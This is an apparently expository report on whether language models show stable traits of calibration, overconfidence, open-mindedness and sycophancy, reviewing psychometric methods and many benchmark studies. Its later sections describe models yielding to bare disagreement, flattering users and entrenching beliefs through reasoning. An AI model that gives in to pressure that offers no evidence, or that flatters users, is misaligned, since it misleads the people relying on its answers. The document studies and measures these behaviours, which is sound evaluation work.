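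Factor analysis doesn't name the factors it finds, so the analyst names each one by looking at the tests with the highest loadings. In the HELM data, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a loading of 1.03 on the factor called reasoning. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) Its scores correlated at 0.92 with scores on school arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues had classified it beforehand as a test of knowledge, and afterwards suggested that models need to reason to avoid the tempting wrong answer. Another possible explanation is that the two davinci models were better at each test for a different reason. The researchers acknowledge that naming factors is somewhat subjective.

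The risk is greater with judgment, where the names imply praise or blame. If calibration, refusal to guess and resistance to pressure all loaded highly on one factor, an analyst could call it "good judgment", "caution" or "the effect of one company's training methods". To choose between these names, the analyst could predict the loading of a new test before running it. For example, a test that penalises needless refusals should load positively if the factor is good judgment and negatively if it is caution.

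### From differences between models to causes inside one

A factor describes differences between models, and even one that is well replicated and correctly named may not correspond to any part of a single model. Krakauer connects this to an old debate about whether the general factor in human intelligence is a real capacity of the mind or a statistical summary. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that overlapping sets of abilities could produce such a factor without any general capacity.

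Suppose models have thousands of small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 60% of them. Any two tests then share 36% of all the skills and correlate at 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. A single factor with a loading of √0.60 = 0.77 on every test would fit these correlations almost perfectly, even though no model has a general trait.

Differences between developers can produce a general factor in a similar way. A company with more money can pay for better training data on programming, history and honesty, and its models will do better on all three even if nothing inside them connects the three behaviours. A buyer could still use the factor to choose between models. But a developer would need other evidence to expect that training a model to be better calibrated would also make it more honest. Kearns makes no causal claim from the leaderboard data and suggests experiments that alter the circuits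 inside a model.

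## Testing whether confidence behaves alike across tasks

If a model's confidence reflects a trait, some feature of it should carry over from one task to the next. That feature might be how high the confidence is, how far it exceeds accuracy, or how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Any of these could be stable while the others are not. Psychologists ran into the same complication when they looked for a general trait of overconfidence in people.

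### Overconfidence in people

In experiments that began in 2023, 381 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs. After each task they estimated their own score, the average score, and how widely everyone's scores would spread. From these answers the researchers calculated three kinds of overconfidence:

- overestimation, or expecting a higher score than one gets
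- overplacement, or exaggerating one's lead over other people
- overprecision, or being too certain, which here meant predicting too narrow a spread of scores

Ten months later, 138 of the fans repeated the tasks and did a fourth. In a separate experiment, 135 football fans forecast ten games in each of two successive weeks.

| Kind of overconfidence | Average correlation between tasks | Between tasks, ten months later | Same task, a week apart |
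|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Overestimation and overplacement look weak as lasting traits compared with scores on personality questionnaires, which correlate at about 0.92 over a week. Some of this is noise, because a score based on ten questions is unreliable. If we take 0.29 as the reliability of overestimation, the correlation of 0.12 between tasks implies a true correlation of about 0.12 / 0.29 = 0.41. That estimate is probably too high, because real changes over the week would also lower the 0.29.

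Overprecision looks much more like a trait, but the measure didn't depend on people's own accuracy. The researchers compared each person's predicted spread with the true spread, which was the same for everyone, so the 0.68 shows only that people who predicted a narrow spread on one task did so on the others. Both this result and the football forecasts suggest that people's level of confidence is more consistent than the particular errors they make. In the football forecasts, the scores people expected correlated at 0.46 between the two weeks, while the scores they got correlated at only 0.14.

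Even that level depends on how the question is asked. When people compared themselves with others, first by estimating scores and then by estimating a percentile, the two answers correlated at only 0.33 to 0.53.

### Asking 20 models whether they can answer

Moran and Whiting examined both the level of language models' confidence and its link to success. They took 421 to 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), LegalBench (clauses in contracts), MATH and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) and SciCode (scientific programming). For each question, they withheld helpful material, such as an encyclopedia passage, the answer options or a worked solution, and asked the model whether it could answer correctly without it. On every benchmark except LegalBench, they also asked models that had succeeded with the material whether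 they would have succeeded without it.

The ordinary correlation between two models' yes/no replies can understate their agreement when one answers yes more often than the other. Suppose model A answers yes to 80% of questions and model B to 20%, and A answers yes to every question that B does. The two agree completely about which questions are easier, but the correlation between their replies is only 0.25.

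Tetrachoric correlation avoids this problem. It assumes that each model's answer depends on an unobserved score for how easy the question is. The scores follow a bell curve across questions, and a model answers yes when its score exceeds its own threshold. The method then estimates how strongly the two models' scores must correlate for both to answer yes as often as they did. In the example, both models would answer yes on 16% of questions (0.8 × 0.2) if their scores were unrelated and on 20% if their scores were identical. They both answered yes on 20%, so their tetrachoric correlation is 1.

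Moran and Whiting calculated this for every pair of models and looked for the main dimensions behind the correlations. They then scored each question on how many models said they could answer it and, separately, on how many did, giving more weight to the models that best reflected the main dimension. The last two columns of the table show how closely the two scores agreed, first on all questions and then on contested ones, where the share of models that said they could answer and the share that did were both between 10% and 90%. All the figures come from asking models in advance whether they could answer.

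| Benchmark | Variation in confidence on first dimension | On second dimension | Confidence and success, all questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.038 | −0.028 |
| MATH | 25% | 12% | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.277 | 0.149 |

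Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual questions the models share a single scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. The second dimension on SQuAD looks too large for a single scale, but they attribute this to models that say yes to nearly everything. Such a model's answers give little information about which questions are harder for it, so its correlations with other models are noisy and some of the shared variation appears as a second dimension. On the factual and legal benchmarks, a model's threshold alone accounted for 63% to 95% of the differences in how strongly models depended on the first dimension. The explanation is fairly convincing for SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, but less so for LegalBench, where the two dimensions are nearly equal and both are larger than shuffled replies would produce.

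The results for mathematics and code are less clear. Many small dimensions are close to the level of shuffled data, and some on Omni-MATH and SciCode are negative, which can't happen with a genuine set of correlations. The bell-curve assumption evidently fails there, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

The drop from 0.591 to 0.230 on SQuAD means that the models agree about difficulty mostly on questions that nearly all of them get right or nearly all get wrong. Some drop was inevitable, because removing the extremes weakens almost any correlation. But 0.230 is still low, and on three of the six benchmarks the correlation for contested questions is close to zero.

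### Which of two models will do better

A company with access to two models might send each question to whichever is more confident. To test whether that would work, Moran and Whiting compared every pair of models on every question using Kendall's tau, which is positive if the more confident model tends to do better and zero if confidence makes no difference. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. Chance alone would rarely produce values even that high, but they fell to zero when the two models had similar accuracy.

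This doesn't mean that the models' confidence was useless. Count success and a yes as 1, and failure and a no as 0. Then, across questions,

Cov(success A − success B, confidence A − confidence B) = Cov(success A, confidence A) + Cov(success B, confidence B) − Cov(success A, confidence B) − Cov(success B, confidence A)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together. If the total is near zero, each model's confidence tracks the other model's success about as well as its own. Moran and Whiting checked this by shuffling the questions separately for the two models while keeping each model's confidence attached to its own result, which removes the last two terms. Tau then rose well above its real value on every benchmark but MATH. So most of what a model's confidence reveals is about the question and very little is about the model. There may not be much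 else to reveal, since the models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions.

MATH was an apparent exception, with an average tau of 0.072 and a link that held among models of equal accuracy. But the link was concentrated in pairs where developers had trained only one model to reason at length (median 0.129), and it wasn't statistically significant in the remaining pairs. The likely reason is that reasoning models tend to solve the problem before they reply. Moran and Whiting identified such replies with a rule that required at least three of five signs, such as numbered steps or a length above 120 words, and checked the rule only by reading a sample. A company choosing between models could still use a yes that comes from solving the problem, but it would already have paid for most of an answer.

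In a further test, other models' opinions often predicted a model's success better than its own did. Moran and Whiting picked a typical model for each benchmark, and two for SQuAD, and asked each one about every question 20 times. They compared its share of yeses with the average of all the models' single replies. The average predicted the chosen model's success better in six of seven cases, and the two were almost equal in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, for example, the average had an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.622 for the model's own share of yeses.

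### A threshold that may travel

The evidence for a trait is that models that said yes more often under one condition tended to do so under others. The median correlation between conditions, three from MATH and two from SQuAD, was about 0.5. How readily models said yes overall was only weakly related to their overall accuracy, so general ability is unlikely to explain the correlation.

The median correlation of 0.5 is still weak evidence. With 20 models, a correlation of that size has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. The typical correlation between mathematics and general knowledge is also probably lower than 0.5. Four of the ten pairs of conditions are within a single benchmark, and one would expect these to have the highest correlations. If they do, the median is the average of the two highest correlations among the six pairs that compare MATH with SQuAD.

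The yes/no format also has limits. A model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure may both say yes, and a high rate of yeses is overconfidence only if accuracy is lower. The prompts asked whether the model would succeed without some missing material, so a no might reflect a belief that the material matters. A one-word reply also leaves out information that the model has already produced. On LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash's repeated replies predicted its success no better than chance (AUROC 0.474). A simple statistical model that used counts of features in the question and in the reasoning Gemini wrote before replying reached 0.788. The statistical model had the advantage of being trained on which answers were right, and it reached 0.662 with the question's features alone, but the reasoning evidently added useful information.

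### How difficulty can pass for a trait

When models state their confidence as a number, researchers can compare the size of a model's error on different tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 11 models on six question sets, following a plan registered in advance. In one new set, LifeEval, the model receives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and estimates how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US government life tables, so the researchers can make the task harder or easier by changing only the margin.

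With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their actual chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The same models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes with difficulty, but by too little.

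An evaluator could easily mistake this for a difference in character. A straight line through those two points gives

confidence = 29% + 0.56 × accuracy

Suppose every model followed that rule exactly. A strong model that is right 90% of the time would state 79% confidence and look underconfident by 11 points, while a weak model that is right 40% of the time would state 51% and look overconfident by 11. If the weak model were weak at trivia, law and medicine, it would look overconfident in all three. The scores would then correlate across subjects even though both models turn difficulty into confidence in the same way.

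Michael and colleagues publish each model's average confidence and accuracy on all six sets. The table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the models. SciQ contains science questions, SAT reading passages, BoolQ true-or-false trivia, and LSAT logic puzzles. In HaluEval, the model rates an answer that someone else supplied, and about half of those answers are false.

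| Model | SciQ | SAT | BoolQ | LSAT | LifeEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −15 | −22 | −3 | −15 | 0 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −6 | +14 | +1 | 0 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −5 | −16 | +8 | +26 | −4 | +44 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | −10 | −21 | +12 | +38 | +27 | +37 |
| GPT-4o | −5 | −14 | +8 | +50 | +5 | +24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3 | +2 | +17 | +55 | +11 | +19 |

No model has the same gap between confidence and accuracy on every task. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident about lifespans, but on HaluEval its confidence in the supplied answers averaged 96%, when only 52% of them were right.

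Ranking all 11 models by their gap on each set tests whether their order is stable. The 15 correlations between pairs of sets have a median of 0.34 and range from −0.18 for BoolQ and HaluEval to 0.99 for SciQ and SAT. SciQ and SAT are both easy four-option tests with the same reply format, so their agreement is weak evidence that a gap carries over to a different kind of task. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap on four sets, but it was also the least accurate model on three of them, so its large gaps may reflect low accuracy rather than a general trait.

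A better test compares models of equal accuracy. On SciQ, SAT, BoolQ and LSAT, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within about a point of each other in accuracy, yet Gemini's average confidence was 13, 17, 17 and 16 points higher. Neither difficulty nor ability can explain such a steady gap. The gap shrinks to 6 points on HaluEval and disappears on LifeEval, though both models may have relied on memorised life tables for LifeEval. A language-model judge found strong signs of this in half of o3's replies and 71% of Gemini's. This is only one pair of models, chosen after seeing the results, but it's probably the clearest sign in these data of a confidence level that belongs to the model.

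A second trait might be how strongly a model's confidence follows difficulty. On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average and hardly changed it when the margin changed, while Claude Sonnet 3.7's confidence followed the real probability closely. The difference remained in replies with no sign of memorised tables. However, Sonnet 3.7 was still overconfident on the LSAT puzzles, where its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 39 points.

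### When the same models rank alike

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, offer data that at first look much better for a general trait. They tested 12 models on obscure facts (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). Their score imagines a user who acts on an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t, gains 1 point if it is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Averaging over every t from 0 to 1 gives, for an answer with confidence s,

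Score = s if right, s + ln(1 − s) if wrong

A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −1.4 and one at 99% scores −3.6, so a few near-certain mistakes can greatly lower a model's average. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26 because Llama made more of its mistakes at nearly full confidence.

The size of the calibration errors varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.5% on the medical questions in MedQA and 73.8% on the mathematics questions, so testing it only on MedQA would not have revealed how poorly calibrated it was on mathematics.

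But the models ranked similarly across tasks. Their ECE rankings correlate at 0.66 between medicine and mathematics, 0.75 between medicine and obscure facts, and 0.89 between obscure facts and mathematics. Accuracy is a likely explanation, since the models with the lowest ECE on AIME were mostly the ones that solved the most problems. Holding AIME accuracy constant lowers the 0.89 to about 0.69, so accuracy may not explain all of the correlation. With only 12 models, though, the interval around 0.69 is wide, from roughly 0.15 to 0.91, and ten of the 12 share a developer with another model.

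The models' ranking also depended on how Wu and colleagues asked for confidence. They gave five of the models a second prompt that asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each. All five scored better on SimpleQA with this prompt, but GPT-4o mini rose from last to third and Grok-3 Mini fell from second to fourth. This study's evidence for a trait therefore applies to models questioned in one particular way.

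### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

The results so far mostly concern the level of confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested whether the ability to pick out one's own mistakes carries over. Twenty models answered 524 questions in six tasks, which included learning invented words, judging what other people believe and comparing numbers. After answering, the model had to keep or withdraw its answer. On five of the tasks, Cacioli's main measure is

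Withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that keeps all its answers, or withdraws them all, has a gap of zero. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers on those five tasks. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even on tasks where every answer was right. Eight models had an average gap of at least 15 points.

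Only eight of the 20 models behaved the same way on all six tasks. Cacioli takes this as evidence that self-monitoring depends on the domain, as it partly does in people. The most extreme case is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose gap was 8 points on the word-learning task and 93 on the number task. But Sonnet answered 86 of the 88 number questions correctly, so the 93-point gap is based on only two mistakes, both of which it withdrew. GLM-5's 59-point gap on the social task is based on five mistakes.

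Cronbach's alpha across the six tasks was 0.54, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.16 between any two of them. Either domain differences or noise would produce a figure that low, and because Cacioli asked each question only once, we can't tell how much each contributed. The labels are also fragile, since moving the cut-offs by five points changes the classification of nine or ten models.

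Cacioli also reports that the ranking by accuracy is largely the reverse of the ranking by withdrawal gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came 13th in accuracy and second in withdrawing its mistakes. But across all the models, the correlation between the two is slightly positive, at 0.16. Cacioli cites a similar reversal in the trivia study of four open models as support, but that reversal mostly disappeared when Cacioli corrected the marking.

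The sixth task let models ask for help before answering. A right answer earned full credit, or half credit with a hint, and declining to answer earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average withdrawal gap but answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers without regulating its behaviour. A simpler reading is that Sonnet had little reason to ask, because it scored 0.910 out of 1 on the task and answering directly earns the most credit whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The correlation of 0.17 between withdrawing mistakes and answering directly is almost no evidence either way on whether the two abilities are separate.

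### Errors that cancel within one benchmark

All of these comparisons treat a benchmark as one task. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question, and is right on 50% of questions about drug doses and 90% of questions about anatomy. On an equal mix of the two, it is right 70% of the time, so its average gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, and so is its ECE. If 80% of the questions are about doses, it is overconfident by 12 points, and if 80% are about anatomy, it is underconfident by 12 points. A model could therefore look overconfident on one medical benchmark and underconfident on another, even if it behaved identically on both.

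An evaluator who suspects this can split the questions by subject, but the groups where the model is miscalibrated may not match any label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method for finding these groups. They calculate an error for each question by subtracting the model's confidence from the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then train a small network to place questions with similar errors close together, and average the errors of neighbouring questions. The training penalises neighbourhoods that are too small, because otherwise the network could isolate each question and fit noise.

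They applied this to 12 models on four datasets, which covered medical and general exam questions and people's preferences between two chatbot replies. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, calibration error in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In those 18, the worse region contained on average 41% of the test questions, which the network had not seen in training. For example, Qwen3-8B looked only moderately miscalibrated on the preference data as a whole, but it was strongly overconfident on one group of replies and strongly underconfident on another. The dataset's own division into "helpful" and "harmless" did not fully reveal these two groups.

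The variation grew with model size in several model families. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly across subjects. If so, a single calibration figure could become less informative as models get better. They tested only base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions, and took confidence from the models' probabilities. Chatbots may therefore show a different pattern. An evaluator testing chatbots can at least keep the mix of question types the same when comparing two benchmarks, or report the gap for each type separately.

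## Measuring open-mindedness apart from giving in to pressure

Evaluators can check a model's confidence against the right answers, but they rarely have a correct answer for how much a model should change its mind. A test that only counts changed answers gives the same score to a model that follows a good argument and to one that gives in to an objection that gives no reasons.

### Actively open-minded thinking in people

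Psychologists have studied a similar trait since the 1990s, when Jonathan Baron described a thinking style called actively open-minded thinking. People with this style weigh new evidence against a belief they favour, spend enough time on a problem before giving up, and consider other people's opinions carefully. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* gives the example item "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". The questionnaire records what people believe good thinking is, which may differ from how they actually think.

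*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) tested whether the scores predict good estimates. In the first study, 183 people looked at a screen of scattered objects for four seconds at a time, as often as they liked, and judged which type was most common. High scorers looked more often and were right more often, though the scores explained only about 3% of the differences in correct choices. In the second, the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight, and the scores no longer predicted accuracy.

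The third study asked 200 people to predict ten American football games after requesting as many facts as they wanted. High scorers again requested more facts, and they did better on the six games that the favourites won. They did slightly worse on the four upsets, where the facts were misleading, but that difference could be due to chance.

The scale therefore seems to predict accuracy mainly because high scorers gather more information. The second study can't rule out a link between the scale and changing one's mind because, as Haran and colleagues note, participants had no earlier belief to revise. Most benchmarks give a language model a fixed prompt and no chance to look for more facts, so they don't test the behaviour that made the trait useful in people.

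Even in people, the link between open-mindedness and forecasting accuracy is weak. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 people who forecast 199 world events over two years. Scores on the questionnaire correlated at −0.10 with Brier scores, where lower is better, compared with −0.22 each for intelligence and political knowledge. Correcting for noise in both measures strengthens the questionnaire's correlation only to about −0.13. Most of the volunteers rated themselves as very open-minded, which would also weaken the correlation. Forecasting accuracy was highly consistent from question to question, and how often people updated their forecasts was one of its main predictors.

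### The same change for different reasons

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.70, and a user then presents evidence that is three times likelier if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem says how far the belief should move:

New odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

The old odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, and a third of that is 0.78. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.78 / 1.78 = 0.44, so the model should now rate the claim as slightly more likely to be false than true.

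If the user had written only "I disagree", and would have written it whether or not the claim was true, the two probabilities in the formula would be equal, so the belief should stay at 0.70. A fall to 0.44 would then be sycophancy. The table shows four hypothetical models that all start at 0.70.

| Model | Belief after the evidence | Belief after "I disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 0.44 | 0.70 |
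| Yields to everything | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Stubborn | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Yields only to pressure | 0.70 | 0.44 |

A test that only offers evidence can't separate the open-minded model from the one that yields to everything. A test that only applies pressure gives the open-minded and stubborn models the same perfect score. An evaluator should therefore run both conditions on the same questions and report two numbers:

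Response to evidence = observed change in log odds / change that Bayes' theorem requires

Response to pressure = change in log odds towards the user's view after a bare disagreement

Subtracting the model's change under pressure from its change in response to evidence would be a mistake, because a stubborn model and one that yields to everything would both score zero if the changes were on the same scale. The evaluator should also include evidence that supports the model's belief. If that evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it should raise the model's confidence from 0.70 to 0.88. A sycophantic model would struggle most when the user's opinion conflicts with the evidence.

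A user's disagreement can be evidence even when the user gives no reason. If the user is a specialist who objects to 80% of false claims and 40% of true ones, "I disagree" should lower the model's belief in a claim from 0.70 to 0.54. *BASIL* (2025) criticizes tests that count switched answers because the prompt meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence. The evaluator can avoid this problem by making clear that the user is guessing.

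In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that makes the same distinction. They call a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response a worse guide to the truth, for example by dropping a needed correction. A shift towards the user because of new evidence doesn't meet the last condition. They have tried the rule on only 48 items so far.

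Existing benchmarks often mix pushback that offers evidence or arguments with pushback that only applies pressure. SycEval, a widely used benchmark, challenges a model's answer with rebuttals that escalate from simple contradiction to arguments and citations. Giving way to an apparent citation is a different mistake from giving way to a contradiction, but an overall rate counts them together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that the main benchmarks each use a fixed form of pushback and never test how much the result depends on it. It also cites an earlier finding that asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. That prompt contains no evidence about the answer, but it may lead a model to recheck its work, so some of those changes could be corrections.

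### Coherence with Bayes' theorem

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured belief updating without involving a user. In one item, they compared how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare and with Jane Austen. They then measured how likely it was to produce "I prefer reading social observers" after each name. Under Bayes' theorem, these last two probabilities determine how far the sentence should shift the odds between the two writers. Finally, they put the sentence before "My favourite author is" and measured how far the odds moved.

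Imran and colleagues' Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the required and observed shifts over 6,460 such comparisons. It was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Across all the models they tested, it correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rose with scores on four of six ability benchmarks. A test of general ability would show the same pattern. They don't report whether models of equal size differ in a lasting way.

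The coefficient also doesn't measure the size of the shifts, which were too small in every model. The Qwen model's shifts were on average about 48% of what its own probabilities required, so in the earlier example it would fall from 0.70 to about 0.58. The test sentences may explain part of this shortfall, since models shifted least when the sentence was improbable to begin with. These were also base models, not chatbots, so the test doesn't measure whether a model yields to a user.

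Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models that can hold a conversation, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model sees 100 coin flips one at a time and predicts the next flip after each. If it starts out regarding every possible bias as equally likely, the correct probability of heads is

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, for instance, the estimated chance of heads should be 16/22, or about 0.73. Small models tended to stay too close to 0.5, and large ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The large models may still have estimated the chance correctly, because the researchers took a model's probability of answering "heads" as its estimate. The prompt was "Predict the next flip", and a model that estimates a 73% chance of heads can reasonably answer "heads" every time.

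In another task, the model had to work out which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings, then predict that viewer's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type better, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. At least in these models, drawing the right conclusion from evidence is evidently a separate skill from using that conclusion.

A task on social conflicts by Samanta and colleagues comes closest to separating evidence from pressure. Models read a post from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and predicted the forum's verdict. They judged the poster more favourably when they took part in a conversation with the poster than when they read the same evidence as observers. In a medical task, conversation also made models worse at judging how urgent a patient's symptoms were. The facts were held constant, so these differences show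 an effect of the social setting, which a count of changed answers would have missed.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether large models react too little or too much to evidence, but they differ in tasks, training and model size. They don't show whether a model that under-reacts on one task does so on others.

### Predictable changes of mind

Bayes' theorem also allows a test that doesn't require the evaluator to know how strong the evidence is. Return to the model that gives a claim a probability of 0.70, and suppose the evidence against it turns up 20% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The model should expect to see it with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. If it appears, the belief should fall to 0.44, and if it doesn't, the belief should rise to 0.82. The average is

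0.32 × 0.44 + 0.68 × 0.82 = 0.70

which is the starting belief. A rational reasoner can't expect to move in a particular direction, because it would then have reason to move already. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test by fitting a line over many questions:

Change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

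The slope M should be zero. A positive M means that reasoning tends to push high beliefs up relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. They tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Another language model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed in that step.

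When models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.10 widens the gap between beliefs of 0.90 and 0.40 by about 0.05 at each step of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero.

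Greater entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. In the forecasting questions where models reasoned alone, combinations of model, prompt and way of reasoning with a slope near zero had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%. At a slope of 0.04, the scores were worse than 0.25. A positive slope could also arise if good reasoning made overly cautious first guesses more extreme, but then the forecasts should improve. Because the prompt and way of reasoning varied along with the model, the link isn't purely a difference between models. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the link for the paper reviews, where acceptance decisions are a noisy standard.

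A slope of zero doesn't show that a model is open-minded, since the stubborn model in the earlier table would have one too. The experiment also covers only a model's own reasoning, without new outside evidence. The martingale test therefore works best alongside the test of evidence and pressure.

The published scores allow a rough check of whether entrenchment is a trait. Without a prompt encouraging critical thinking, the six models' scores correlate at 0.59 between forecasting and contested opinions, 0.74 between forecasting and paper reviews, and 0.81 between opinions and reviews. With the prompt, the correlations fall to 0.14, 0.15 and 0.42. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest forecasting slope of the six without the prompt (0.076) and the lowest with it (0.007). With six models, even a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98, so neither set of correlations is enough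 to establish whether entrenchment is a trait.

### Telling a model to be open-minded

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini a written belief about an ethical question, such as whether an insurance seller had acted in bad faith, and told them how open-minded to be. The models then read an argument for the other side. All three changed their belief more often when told to be more open-minded.

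The models also filled in a personality questionnaire with an open-mindedness scale. Their scores partly matched their behaviour, since GPT-4o-mini showed limited change on both measures. But at high levels of instructed open-mindedness, Phi-4 changed its belief more often than Llama 3.3, the reverse of what the questionnaire scores suggested. This mismatch is weak evidence against either measure, because the scale mainly covers curiosity, art and imagination, and Bilgin and colleagues say they don't regard it as validated for language models.

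More importantly, the instruction to be open-minded made models move more often both toward the side that had won an earlier debate about the case and away from it. It seems to have made them easier to sway, whatever the quality of the argument. Asking a model to be open-minded may therefore make it more compliant rather than better at weighing evidence.

Instructed behaviour shows what a model can do when told, which depends partly on how well it follows instructions, but not what it does when nobody mentions open-mindedness. To learn about a default trait, an evaluator would need to test the models with no instruction and then check whether they keep the same order at every instructed level. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to move overall, which may reflect a lasting difference, but Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 swapped ranks as the instruction changed.

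### Whether sycophancy is one thing

Giving in to pressure may itself combine several tendencies. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people in three samples each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The final scale has eight items and three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In the third sample, the factors correlated at 0.44 to 0.58, and a three-factor model fit clearly better than a one-factor model. But a general factor still accounted for 61% of the variation in total scores, and for 70% in the second sample.

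These results concern how people perceive conversations, so they can't show that language models differ along the same lines. The design may also have strengthened the general factor. In the samples used to finalize the scale, the researchers had instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user. These instructions raise or lower agreement and flattery together, even if the two are unrelated in ordinary models. The scale also doesn't account for whether the user was right, so a chatbot that supports a user's correct view scores higher on uncritical agreement than one that disputes it.

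Excitement fits least well with the other factors. Chatbots told to be sycophantic scored far higher on uncritical agreement and obsequiousness but only moderately higher on excitement. People trusted excited chatbots more and obsequious ones less. Training a model to get a low total score might remove enthusiasm that users like and that doesn't harm accuracy.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai tested whether sycophancy correlates with agreeableness, a broad personality trait that includes trust and avoiding conflict, in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026). They had 13 small models play 275 characters and respond to 4,950 opinions, many ending in a question like "Don't you agree?". In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B the correlation was −0.48, and Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character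 it played.

Those correlations compare characters within one model, so they don't show that agreeable models are sycophantic. The averages in the same study are better evidence about lasting differences between models. Most models agreed less often when playing characters than when answering as themselves; for Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 36% to 5%. Yet models that agreed more often as themselves also tended to agree more often in character, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 13 models, or 0.67 without the model that always agreed. This is some evidence of a trait that persists when a model changes roles, though both rates come from the same prompts and the same keyword-based scoring. The prompts also contain opinions without evidence, so a model could score low by being stubborn.

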